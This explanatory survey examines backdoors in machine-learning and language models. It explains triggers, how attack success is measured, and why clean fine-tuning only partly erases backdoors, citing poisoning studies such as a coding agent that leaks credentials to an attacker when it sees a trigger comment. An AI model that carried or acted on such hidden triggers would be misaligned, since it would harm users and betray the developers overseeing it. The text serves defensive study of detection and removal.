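# Whether clean fine-tuning removes backdoors, and why fixed triggers are easier to detect than varying ones

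## What a backdoor is and how its survival and visibility are measured

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a machine-learning model give an output chosen by an attacker when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. The attacker's chosen output, called the target output, may be a label, a piece of text or an action. Backdoors matter most to people who rely on models or training data from somebody else. Two practical questions for them are whether further training on clean data breaks the link between the trigger and the target output, and why a trigger that stays the same is easier to find than one that changes from input to input.

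The best-known image example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a US traffic-sign detector on pictures that included some mislabelled signs with a small sticker on them. The detector labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs about 90% of the time when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note at the bottom. Its average accuracy on pictures without the square was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean data. It also labelled a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

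Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example for text. A language model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model still answers Lima. When "Quartz ledger:" precedes the same question, the backdoored model agrees with the guess of Quito. Other researchers choose cruder effects because they are easy to count. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used one trigger that made the model produce gibberish and another that switched its output from English to German.

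An attacker can put a backdoor into a model through its training data or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the first case, the attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the target output, and somebody else unknowingly trains on them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this backdoor poisoning and uses "model poisoning" for attacks that modify the trained model directly. An attacker who supplies the finished model has the most freedom, and the recipient may never see a poisoned example.

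Recipients usually fine-tune such a model, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task. The loss measures how far the model's outputs on those examples are from the desired ones. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning is clean when the data contain neither the trigger nor target outputs planted as an attack.

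### Attack success, false triggers and clean accuracy

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it anyway. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write the two as averages over test inputs x:

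ASR = average over x of 1[π(x ⊕ δ) = a*]

FTR = average over x of 1[π(x) = a*]

Here π is the model, δ is the trigger, x ⊕ δ is the input with the trigger added, and a* is the target output. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives the target output and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a tester who knows the trigger runs 100 inputs with it and 100 without it. The model gives the target output for 92 of the triggered inputs and one of the clean ones, so the ASR is 92% and the FTR is 1%. Samples of this size are common (Zhan and colleagues also use 100 of each), but the estimates are imprecise. A 95% confidence interval around 92 in 100 runs from roughly 85% to 96%, and one false trigger in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. A 5% rate would produce 50,000 false triggers in a million ordinary requests, which somebody would probably notice, while a rate of one in a million could go unnoticed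 for years.

An ASR of 92% would not indicate a backdoor if the FTR were 90%, because the model would then be giving the target output on nearly every prompt, with or without the trigger. The trigger text might also produce that output in any model, poisoned or not. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) controlled for this by giving the triggered prompts to models that had never trained on poisoned data, and concluded that the backdoor depended on both the poisoned data and the trigger.

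Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model handles correctly. It was about 88% in Khilar's models. An attacker wants to keep it from falling, since the owner would notice a drop. Souly and colleagues use the term differently for their language-switching backdoor, to mean the share of untriggered outputs that do not switch language, which is 100% minus the FTR. A model can score perfectly on this second measure and still get worse at its task. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, put a backdoor into Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI. The backdoor never misfired on FLEURS, a standard set of clean recordings, but the model's word error rate on those recordings rose from 6.7% to 13.2%.

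Near-trigger accuracy measures how precisely the backdoor distinguishes its trigger from similar phrases. The tester replaces the trigger with a similar phrase (say, "Quartz folder:" for "Quartz ledger:") and counts how often the model still behaves normally. If 5 of 100 such inputs produce the target output, near-trigger accuracy is 95%. A low value is bad for the attacker because a tester could set off the backdoor without guessing the exact phrase.

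Persistence is how much of the ASR remains after a stated amount of further training. Measuring it requires keeping the test the same, because ASR depends on how the trigger is presented as well as on the model. After one round of clean fine-tuning, a model of Zhan and colleagues had an ASR of 20% with the trigger at a random point in the interaction and 2% with it at the earliest possible point. For images, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* that attacks with a fixed trigger become unreliable when the trigger in the test picture differs from the one used in training. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) traces this to the trigger's location and appearance, which can change unintentionally when the trigger is photographed. ASR also varies between training runs. The speech backdoor in Whisper-medium worked on an average of 90.2% of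 the target speaker's clips, with a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points over three runs.

ASR is also a coarse measure, since each output either matches the target or does not. The backdoor loss is finer and can show that a backdoor is weakening before ASR drops. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target output on a triggered input, averaged over inputs, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. If a model always gives its most probable output and the probability of the target falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51 but ASR does not change.

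### Kinds of trigger

Triggers differ in how much stays the same from one triggered input to the next.

| Kind of trigger | Example | What triggered inputs share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed content in a fixed place | The same bright pixels in the bottom right corner of every picture | Content and place |
| Fixed content in changing places | One code comment at a randomly chosen line | Content |
| A pattern generated for each input | A pattern computed from the very picture that carries it | The function that makes the pattern |
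| An abstract property | Syntax, style or perplexity | The property, with no particular word in common |
| A condition outside the wording | The length of the input, or who is speaking | The condition |

The bright pixels come from experiments by Gu and colleagues on handwritten digits, and the code comment comes from the software-writing agents that Zhan and colleagues studied. The generated patterns come from the attacks that Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) set out to detect in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*. In these attacks, a trigger generator g takes the input x and returns a trigger g(x) made for that input alone. If an attacker adds the pattern computed from one picture to a different picture, the model classifies the second picture correctly.

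Abstract properties serve as triggers mostly in text. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of backdoors in text classifiers, gives the example of a syntax trigger that turns "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The trigger is the new sentence structure, which keeps the meaning and adds few new words. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, can also be a trigger, because model-written text tends to differ in perplexity from human-written text.

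Some triggers don't change the wording of the input. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the input's length, so a conversation can activate the backdoor as it grows longer, without anyone typing anything unusual. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) uses the turn number in a dialogue. Krčo and colleagues use one person's natural voice, which is present in the audio but not in the transcript.

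Triggers are usually called static if their content is the same in every input, and dynamic if their content or position varies or if they are an abstract property. However, definitions differ. Li and colleagues call a trigger static when it has the same appearance in the same area of every picture. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly counts triggers as dynamic when their pattern and location vary. Ma and colleagues require each input to have its own trigger, so they exclude the attack from *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks* from their tests. Zeng and colleagues consider only whether the literal content changes, so a fixed word is static wherever it appears in the sentence. Vassilev and colleagues apply "dynamic" to a trigger whose location changes. A fixed patch or word that changes position can therefore count as either static or dynamic, which makes a claim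 that a defence handles dynamic triggers hard to judge without knowing which definition it uses.

### What the defender holds

A defender's options depend on what they can access. Zeng and colleagues sort detection methods by whether they examine training samples, incoming inputs or a finished model.

Whoever trains the model can search the training data for poisoned examples. Vassilev and colleagues note that this works better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the data. An attacker may not need a large fraction to backdoor a language model. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents, or 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), were enough to backdoor a model of 13 billion parameters.

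The operator of a model service sees inputs as they arrive and can try to block those that contain a trigger. Ma and colleagues assume a defender in this position, with access to the model's internal activity and a small set of clean data. Such a defender can detect a trigger only once an attacker uses it, and only by monitoring something that reveals it. An operator who screens transcripts, for example, would miss a trigger that consists of somebody's voice.

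The remaining case is someone who has only the finished model, such as a developer who has downloaded it or the maintainer of a site that hosts it. What else they can compare it with varies. Khilar's auditor has the suspect weights, the base model they came from and a few clean fine-tunes of that base, but has no poisoned examples and does not run the suspect model. A developer who cannot get the base model has less information.

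This last defender cannot measure ASR, because doing so takes triggered inputs, and making those requires the trigger. A defender who does not know the target output cannot measure the FTR either, since there is no definite output to count. Clean accuracy can be measured but does not help. Gu and colleagues point out that a validation set of clean images cannot reveal their backdoor, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the same of capability tests on clean inputs. Guessing the trigger blindly is not feasible. The model in Khilar's example has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them, so there are about 6 × 10^18 strings of that length. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 185,000 years.

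This makes retraining tempting. It requires clean data and computing time but no knowledge of the trigger, and many developers were going to fine-tune the model anyway. But the developer can't tell from clean accuracy whether retraining worked, because clean accuracy is normal with or without the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues could report that clean fine-tuning cut an ASR from 100% to 20% only because they had planted the backdoor and knew the trigger.

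Recovering even a fragment of a trigger may be enough to confirm a backdoor. Khilar's method recovered the single token "ledger" from the weights, and Khilar estimates that an auditor could confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying the obvious completions. The developer could then use the completed phrase to test the model again after retraining.

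## What a clean training step does to the link between trigger and target

Clean fine-tuning data contain no triggered inputs, so no example penalises the model for giving the target output when the trigger appears. *BAN* (2024), a paper on detecting backdoors, gives this as the reason ordinary fine-tuning is poor at removing them. Yet Zhan and colleagues greatly weakened their backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data.

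### Weights that ordinary and triggered inputs share

A triggered input is mostly an ordinary input, and the model processes both kinds with many of the same weights. When training on a clean example changes one of those weights, it also changes the model's output on triggered inputs.

Suppose a model has two weights. Weight 1 applies to every input, and weight 2 applies only to inputs with the trigger. The model adds the weights that apply to get a score s, and the probability of the target output is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If weight 1 is −3 and weight 2 is 6, an ordinary input has a score of −3 and a 5% probability of producing the target output, while a triggered input has a score of 3 and a 95% probability. No clean example has the target output as its correct answer, so training on clean examples lowers weight 1. When weight 1 reaches −6, a triggered input has a score of 0 and a 50% probability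 of producing the target output. The backdoor is now weaker, but weight 2, which holds what the model learned about the trigger, is still 6 because no clean example contains the trigger.

This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task makes a model worse at an earlier one. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, treat the backdoor as one task in a sequence and measure forgetting by drift, the change in the model's output on inputs from the earlier task. For small changes in the weights,

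drift on x ≈ ∇f(x) · (θ_after − θ_before)

The model's output on input x is f(x), and ∇f(x) is the direction of change in the weights θ that alters this output fastest. Drift is the change in f(x) during training, and forgetting is the sum of the squared drifts. If training moves the weights at right angles to ∇f(x) for every triggered input, the drift on those inputs is zero and the backdoor stays as it was.

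In the extreme case, a backdoor depends only on weights that clean data never affect. Many image networks use neurons that output zero unless their total input is positive. If such a neuron outputs zero on every clean input, small changes to the weights leading into or out of it don't affect the clean loss, so the gradients for those weights are zero and clean fine-tuning doesn't change them. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) offered this explanation in *Fine-Pruning* after finding neurons in a face-recognition network that responded to triggered faces but were nearly inactive on clean ones.

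In their experiments, fine-tuning on clean data cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% for the face backdoor, from 77% to 43.5% for one in a spoken-digit recogniser, and only from 99.1% to 92.1% for one in a traffic-sign detector, where any wrong label counted as a success. The limiting case is not the general one because a neuron with low average activity can still respond to some clean inputs, and a triggered input also passes through layers that clean inputs use heavily. Clean updates can therefore usually reach some part of a backdoor.

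Liu and colleagues also tested versions of the three models in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Clean updates should reach these backdoors more easily, and they did in the traffic-sign detector, where ASR fell from 89.9% to 41.9%. But in the speech model ASR fell only from 78% to 52%, a smaller drop than in the original version, and in the face model it fell to 0% in both versions. The number of neurons the two behaviours share is therefore a poor guide to how much of the backdoor will survive, which also depends on the direction in which the clean data push the shared weights.

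### The first-order rule

Zhan and colleagues derive a rule for that direction. Write L_bd for the backdoor loss and G_bd for its gradient, and write G_cl for the gradient of the loss on clean data. One step of clean fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the weights from θ to

θ′ = θ − η G_cl

For a small change d in the weights, the backdoor loss changes by about G_bd · d. This is the first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope close to the starting point. Replacing d with −η G_cl gives

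L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η G_bd · G_cl

The inner product G_bd · G_cl multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is negative when the changes that reduce the clean loss mostly increase the backdoor loss. Because of the minus sign, a negative product predicts an increase in the backdoor loss, which means that clean training weakens the backdoor. A positive product predicts that clean training strengthens the backdoor, and zero predicts no change.

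Small steps can add up to a large change. As an invented example, suppose the backdoor loss is 0.1, which means that the model gives the target output with probability e^(−0.1), or 0.90. If η is 0.01 and the product stays at −2, each step adds 0.02 to the loss. After 100 steps with no triggered examples, the loss is 2.1 and the probability is 0.12.

In the two-weight model, the negative product comes entirely from weight 1, because the clean gradient for weight 2 is zero. Reducing weight 1 lowers the clean loss and raises the backdoor loss, so the two gradients have opposite signs for that weight. The product is only about −0.002 because the model already gives the right answer about 95% of the time in both cases, so both losses are nearly flat.

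### Strength and compatibility in real models

From this formula Zhan and colleagues take two properties of a backdoored model that might determine how well the backdoor survives. Backdoor strength is

S = −log(L_bd + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. Gradient compatibility is

C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖

where ‖G_bd‖ is the length of the backdoor gradient. Compatibility is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the direction of the backdoor gradient, and it has the same sign as the inner product. With it, the predicted change in backdoor loss per step becomes −η‖G_bd‖C. A value near zero can mean that the gradients are almost perpendicular, but it can also mean that the clean gradient is short because the clean data have little left to teach the model.

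They inserted an ordinary backdoor into each of three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and then measured both properties. The losses in the table follow from the strengths.

| Model | Strength S | Approximate backdoor loss | Compatibility C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 | 0.00007 | −0.121 |
| 7B | 10.9 | 0.00002 | −0.079 |
| 30B | 10.0 | 0.00005 | −0.135 |

Compatibility was negative at every size, so the rule predicts erosion in all three models, and ASR did fall sharply in each. The 7B model had the strongest backdoor and the compatibility closest to zero, and retained the most ASR. This fits the theory, though three models is a small sample. Zhan and colleagues also computed compatibility on clean examples separate from those they later used for fine-tuning, so the match depends on the two sets producing similar gradients.

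A better test compares variants of one backdoored model. Zhan and colleagues selected variants with nearly the same compatibility, between −0.009 and 0.008, and gave them the same clean fine-tuning. Afterwards, ASR ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors up to 95% for the strongest. In two other comparisons, they varied compatibility and kept strength nearly constant (12.8 to 13.0 in one, 14.5 to 14.8 in the other). ASR after fine-tuning generally rose with compatibility, although not at every point.

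The size of strength's effect is a little surprising. A backdoor with a strength of 9.5 has a loss of about 0.00007, and one with a strength of 14 has a loss below 0.000001. If clean training added the same amount to each, their losses would end up practically equal. A likely reason they don't is that the backdoor gradient shrinks along with the loss. In the two-weight model, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the target output on a triggered input. When p is close to 1, a clean step barely changes the loss, and a series of similar steps multiplies the odds against the target by a roughly constant factor.

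Suppose those odds double every 100 steps (again an invented figure). The target's probability would then fall to 50% after about 325 steps for a backdoor with a loss of 0.1, and after about 1,660 steps for one with a loss of 0.00001. The two losses differ by less than 0.1, but the stronger backdoor lasts about five times as long. Its ASR would stay high for most of that time and then fall fairly quickly.

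### How far the rule reaches

The derivation describes one small step from a known starting point. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned for 3,000 steps, during which both gradients could change in length and direction, so they present the analysis as local. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so the actual step can point in a somewhat different direction from the formula's.

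The variants separate strength from compatibility only roughly, since both depend on the same weights. The same 470 sequences also appeared in both the clean data used to prepare the variants and the data used for the later fine-tuning. With this earlier data split, an ordinary 7B backdoor kept an ASR of 40%, compared with 20% when Zhan and colleagues separated the data strictly. The 23% and 95% are therefore better evidence that strength matters than of the ASR to expect in practice.

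The derivation covers supervised fine-tuning, where the clean gradient comes from example outputs, but not reinforcement learning, where the model trains on rewards for outputs it produced itself.

The rule does not easily explain one result in the strength comparison. Compatibility in those variants was so close to zero that the first step should have barely changed the backdoor loss, yet the weakest ones ended with an ASR of 23%. They probably started with a high ASR, because the lowest strength was 2.25, which corresponds to a target probability of about 0.90. Either compatibility became negative during training or something outside the first-order formula eroded the backdoor.

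In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) report a more direct conflict with the sign rule. They inserted an ordinary backdoor into a language model and measured a cosine similarity of 0.20 between its gradient and the clean gradient. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Under the sign rule, a positive value should mean that clean training reinforces the backdoor, but ASR fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning on SST-2, a standard sentiment-classification dataset of film-review sentences.

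A gradient similarity of 0.20 is low but positive, so it is not a conflict in the sense of the first-order rule, although Cui and colleagues describe it as misalignment. The result does not refute the rule either. They took the gradients with respect to the vectors that the model's last layer produces for each token, and a positive similarity between those gradients does not guarantee a positive product over all the weights. A single similarity value also cannot describe the gradients throughout a training run.

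Curvature could explain both results. The next term in the Taylor expansion gives

L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η G_bd · G_cl + ½ η² G_cl · H G_cl

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss, which describes how its slope changes from place to place. After successful training on the backdoor, the weights are near a minimum of the backdoor loss, and the loss curves upwards in most directions from there. The curvature term is then positive whatever the sign of the inner product.

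The curvature term is negligible for one step but grows with the square of the distance travelled. Suppose the initial backdoor loss is 0.1, the learning rate is 0.01, the inner product is +0.1 and G_cl · H G_cl is 1, with the clean gradient and the curvature constant. The first step lowers the backdoor loss by about 0.001, as the sign rule predicts. After 100 steps in the same direction, the first-order term has contributed −0.1 and the curvature term +0.5, which raises the loss to 0.5 and lowers the probability of the target from 0.90 to 0.61.

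Two other derivations also account for step size. Cui and colleagues derive an upper limit on the backdoor loss after an update. The limit rises with the square of the update's size and falls with the product of its size and the cosine similarity, so positive similarity lowers the limit below the initial loss only when the update is small enough. *BadCLIP++* (2026) gives a bound for a single clean step in models that match images with text. It concludes that clean fine-tuning does not reduce ASR if the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small, and it checks curvature in a separate experiment. The sign rule is therefore more plausible when fine-tuning is short and the learning rate is low.

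### Loss landscapes and overlapping features

Some researchers explain the survival of backdoors by the shape of the clean loss. Training lowers the loss until it reaches a local minimum, where no small change to the weights would lower it further. A backdoored model that already performs well on clean data may be at such a minimum. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, describes an analysis in which the magnitudes of a model's weights barely changed during fine-tuning. The researchers who did the analysis suggested that fine-tuning cannot move the model out of the minimum where it starts. Some retraining methods try to force the model out.

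The landscape account is compatible with the first-order rule. At a minimum of the clean loss, the clean gradient G_cl is zero, and so is its inner product with any backdoor gradient. The landscape explains why the training steps may be small, and the inner product gives their effect. The evidence about magnitudes is weak, though, because a set of weights can change direction a great deal and keep the same overall size. The account applies best to a defender who retrains on the task the model has already learned, since a developer who fine-tunes for a new task usually starts with a substantial clean gradient.

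*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) explains backdoor survival by how much the features the network uses for clean and triggered inputs overlap. It proves that if clean training moves the weights at right angles to the gradients of the outputs on triggered inputs, those outputs do not change. The backdoor then survives, as it does with dormant neurons, but the clean and backdoor behaviours can share every neuron as long as the effects of the weight changes on the triggered outputs cancel out. The proof treats the network's output as linear in its weights, which is an approximation.

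For gradients that are not perpendicular, they derive an upper limit on the backdoor's average squared error:

error after clean training ≤ 2 × error before + 2 × average squared change in output

The squared change has its own upper limit, which grows with the overlap between clean and backdoor gradients and with the distance between the model's outputs on clean data and the correct answers. The change is therefore small when the model already fits the clean data, as in the landscape account. Large overlap permits a large change but does not guarantee one, so the limit does not support Zhang and colleagues' inference that large overlap leads to mitigation of the backdoor.

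To test persistence, they trained an image classifier on poisoned data for 10 epochs (passes through the data) and then on clean data alone for 100. Accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and ASR was still 100% at the end. The angle between the clean and backdoor gradients was about 73°, which they treat as nearly perpendicular. But the cosine of 73° is 0.29, and if the angle reflects the sign of the product, the first-order rule would predict that clean training mildly reinforces the backdoor. The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can survive long clean training, but it does not show whether the clean updates left the backdoor unaffected or reinforced it.

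More overlap lets clean training change the backdoor more, and the sign of the product gives the direction of that change, at least initially. This distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction in the literature. Zhu and colleagues write that greater similarity between tasks causes more forgetting, whereas Cui and colleagues cite work in which it causes less. Zhu and colleagues square the drift, so their measure of forgetting is equally large whether the target output becomes less likely or more likely. They also say that a training task meant to erase a backdoor must be both parallel to the backdoor task and antagonistic to it. Cui and colleagues use "similarity" to mean that the gradients point the same way.

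Some backdoors make a chat model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Developers may later use safety training to teach the model to refuse such requests, with examples that don't contain the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Cao and colleagues which found that adding a short trigger barely changes the activity in the model's middle layers, because the harmful request still dominates it. The refusal examples therefore act on nearly the same internal activity as the triggered requests and teach the opposite response, and such backdoors became almost ineffective after one round of training. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task should weaken the backdoor less in the same number of steps, because its examples lack this overlap and don't teach the model to refuse.

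A backdoor that clean training hardly affects can be easier to remove by other means. Zhang and colleagues found that several repair methods, including pruning (deleting suspect neurons), worked better on backdoors whose gradients were nearly perpendicular to the clean gradients, because the weights responsible are easier to tell apart from the rest.

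## How much ordinary clean training weakens backdoors in language models

Clean training weakened the backdoor in most of the language-model experiments that measured this, with effects ranging from a slow decline over billions of tokens to almost complete erasure. Most of these experiments used ordinary backdoors, which were not designed to survive further training. Attackers can make backdoors more durable. In one test by Zhan and colleagues, doing so raised the attack success rate (ASR) after clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74%. Results for ordinary backdoors therefore don't establish the upper limit on survival.

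### Continued pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) inserted backdoors at this stage by poisoning 0.1% of the data, then trained the models to be assistants. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, a backdoor that produced gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred answers, while backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training may explain the difference, since its examples of refusing harmful requests counteract only the second kind of backdoor. The models had up to 7 billion parameters and were all trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter than developers normally use.

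Souly and colleagues measured how clean training affects a backdoor during pretraining. They started with the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model, from about halfway through its original training. They trained it on mixtures of clean and poisoned text until a three-word trigger made it switch from English to German almost every time. Then they trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for a total of at least about 3.6 billion tokens, or 1.2% of a full pretraining run. The attack success rate (ASR) declined slowly, and by different amounts for different mixtures.

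The ASR curves of two backdoors also crossed. Both started near 100%, but the one that lost ASR faster at first had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. If each backdoor had its own constant rate of decay, the slower one would have stayed ahead. An early drop is a poor basis for predicting how much of a backdoor will remain later. Suppose (with invented figures) that one backdoor falls to 60% after 1,000 steps and then levels off at 50%, while another is still at 80% after 1,000 steps but reaches 40% after 3,000. Anyone who stopped measuring at 1,000 steps would wrongly conclude that the second backdoor was more persistent.

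The mixtures differed in how often a batch contained poisoned text and in how much of that batch was poisoned. Souly and colleagues draw no general conclusion about how these factors affect persistence because they have only three data points. Even if the three curves stayed in the same order throughout, they could hardly separate the effects of the two factors. The researchers also say they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, the fine-tuning and safety training that an assistant goes through before release.

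In another experiment, Pythia was trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then on 995 clean ones to complete the run. The attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of the number of clean steps lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 100 to 200 steps lowered it by 5 points, going from 400 to 800 would also lower it by about 5. The curve drops steeply at first and then nearly flattens, and a developer who stopped training once it flattened would still have a model with a partly working backdoor.

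Accuracy on phrases similar to the trigger recovered to almost 100%, much faster than the attack success rate (ASR) fell. A short period of clean training can therefore leave a backdoor mostly intact while making it harder to find by trying similar phrases.

The longest clean-training test, counted in steps, used a masked diffusion model. Most language models write one token after another, but this kind starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many rounds. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in such models by altering both the training data and the training procedure. For the clean-training test, they used a 139-million-parameter model they had trained from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A single trigger word made it produce a fixed text with an ASR of 100%. They then trained it on clean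 WikiText-103 with the original learning rate and batch size, and took measurements at five points from 5,000 to 75,000 steps, the length of the original training.

Cao and colleagues conclude that their backdoor is more persistent under clean fine-tuning than one planted by ordinary data poisoning. This doesn't show how much of their backdoor survived, since it could outlast the other and still lose most of its attack success rate (ASR). The ordinary attack may also have started out weaker. Before any clean training, it reached an ASR of 91% with one trigger and 97% with the other at the same poisoning rate. The model had also already learned the text used for clean fine-tuning, so the gradients were probably small and probably weakened both backdoors less than training on new text would have.

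### Supervised fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened a backdoor much more in Meta's assistant model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger and refuse those that didn't. They then fine-tuned it only on harmless instructions and answers. After 100,000 of these examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. At their stated batch size of 32, this is about 3,100 steps, although a caption in the paper gives 32,000.

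None of the 100,000 examples trained the model to refuse anything, so the backdoor weakened without any training against its target output. It may have faded along with other things the model had learned. In a separate check, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples without any poison cut the model's score on 100 easy science questions from 95% to 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the answer format, because the fine-tuned model often explained its answer when the test expected a letter.

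Backdoors weakened after far fewer examples when the training data directly opposed the target output. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored versions of GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, the opposite of the language switch that the trigger produced. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate (ASR) to below 30%, but even 1,000 did not bring it to zero. In Pythia 6.9B, 2,000 such examples brought ASR almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues call this simulated alignment because it stands in for safety training against an unwanted behaviour. A developer can choose such data without knowing the trigger, but has to know or guess the target output. This makes the test more favourable to the defender than fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

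Zhan and colleagues studied a scenario in which a developer obtains a backdoored model and turns it into an agent that fixes software. When the agent came across a particular code comment, it ran a command that sent a file of credentials to the attacker. The developer fine-tuned the model on 5,000 clean records of successfully completed tasks, using 3,000 updates of eight records each, or almost five passes through the data. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion one and 7% in the 30-billion one. ASR rose and fell during training, so a single measurement partway through could have been misleading.

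For each of these figures, the model continued 100 prefixes once each. A prefix is the recorded beginning of a task with the trigger inserted. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 14% for the 30B model and 13% to 29% for the 7B model. The 7B model probably kept more of its backdoor than the 30B model, but the difference between 7% and 8% is well within sampling error.

An attack success rate of 7% also leaves a substantial risk if the agent meets the trigger repeatedly. If each encounter had an independent 7% chance of success, the attacker would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten encounters. At 20% per encounter, that chance would be 89%.

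The 30B result is also limited because inserting the backdoor badly damaged the model. The share of test problems it solved fell from 34% to 7%, and was 5% after clean fine-tuning. A developer who ran an ordinary benchmark would probably have rejected the model. Its final ASR was low, but clean fine-tuning might affect a backdoor differently in a model whose abilities were intact.

Cui and colleagues compared clean training on the backdoored task with later training on other tasks. They used a text version of the BadNets attack with an unoptimised trigger, poisoning the film-review dataset SST-2 so that a fixed string of rare tokens made the model reply that it could not answer. They fine-tuned the backdoored models first on clean SST-2 data, then on programming problems and school mathematics, with some clean SST-2 examples mixed in so that the models would not forget the first task.

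The same-task round cut ASR from 100% to 70% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 46% to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 87% to 4% in LLaMA3.2-1B. After the cross-task round, ASR was below 30% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2% in LLaMA3.2-1B. Only Qwen2.5-0.5B still had much of a backdoor before the second round. The further drop in its ASR does not prove that unrelated tasks weaken backdoors more than the original task does, because the second round followed the first and included more SST-2 data.

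Cui and colleagues also tested BadEdit, a method that writes a backdoor directly into the weights. Its ASR went from 69% to 48% and then 51% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 53% to 54% and then 52% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 49% to 53% and then 55% in LLaMA3.2-1B. They describe this as strong persistence at a low ASR. But SST-2 has only two labels, in nearly equal numbers. If BadEdit's target was one of those labels, an accurate model with no backdoor would give it for about half of the triggered inputs. Cui and colleagues kept BadEdit's original setup and report ASR and clean accuracy. They don't report a false trigger rate, so an ASR near 50% is weak evidence that any backdoor survived.

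### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Many developers follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues trained their fine-tuned agents with 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks. An agent earned the full reward for solving the problem and a partial reward for proposing a fix that resembled the correct one. The attack success rate (ASR) went from 8% to 7% in the 3B model, stayed at 20% in the 7B model and went from 7% to 8% in the 30B model. Each rate was measured on 100 prefixes, so the one-point changes are too small to distinguish from noise.

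With the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the attack success rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12%, but the 95% intervals overlap (about 3% to 12% and 7% to 20%). The 3B and 7B models stayed at 0% and 2% in the same setting, so the increase was not consistent across model sizes.

An earlier version of the experiment, which separated the attacker's and the developer's data less strictly, gives better evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen what is left of a backdoor. ASR in the 7B model rose from 51% to 70% with the trigger at the earliest point. A 19-point jump is unlikely to be sampling error, but it could be peculiar to one training run, and the same model gained only about 3 points with the trigger at a random point. Zhan and colleagues leave open what caused the increases and whether they would recur.

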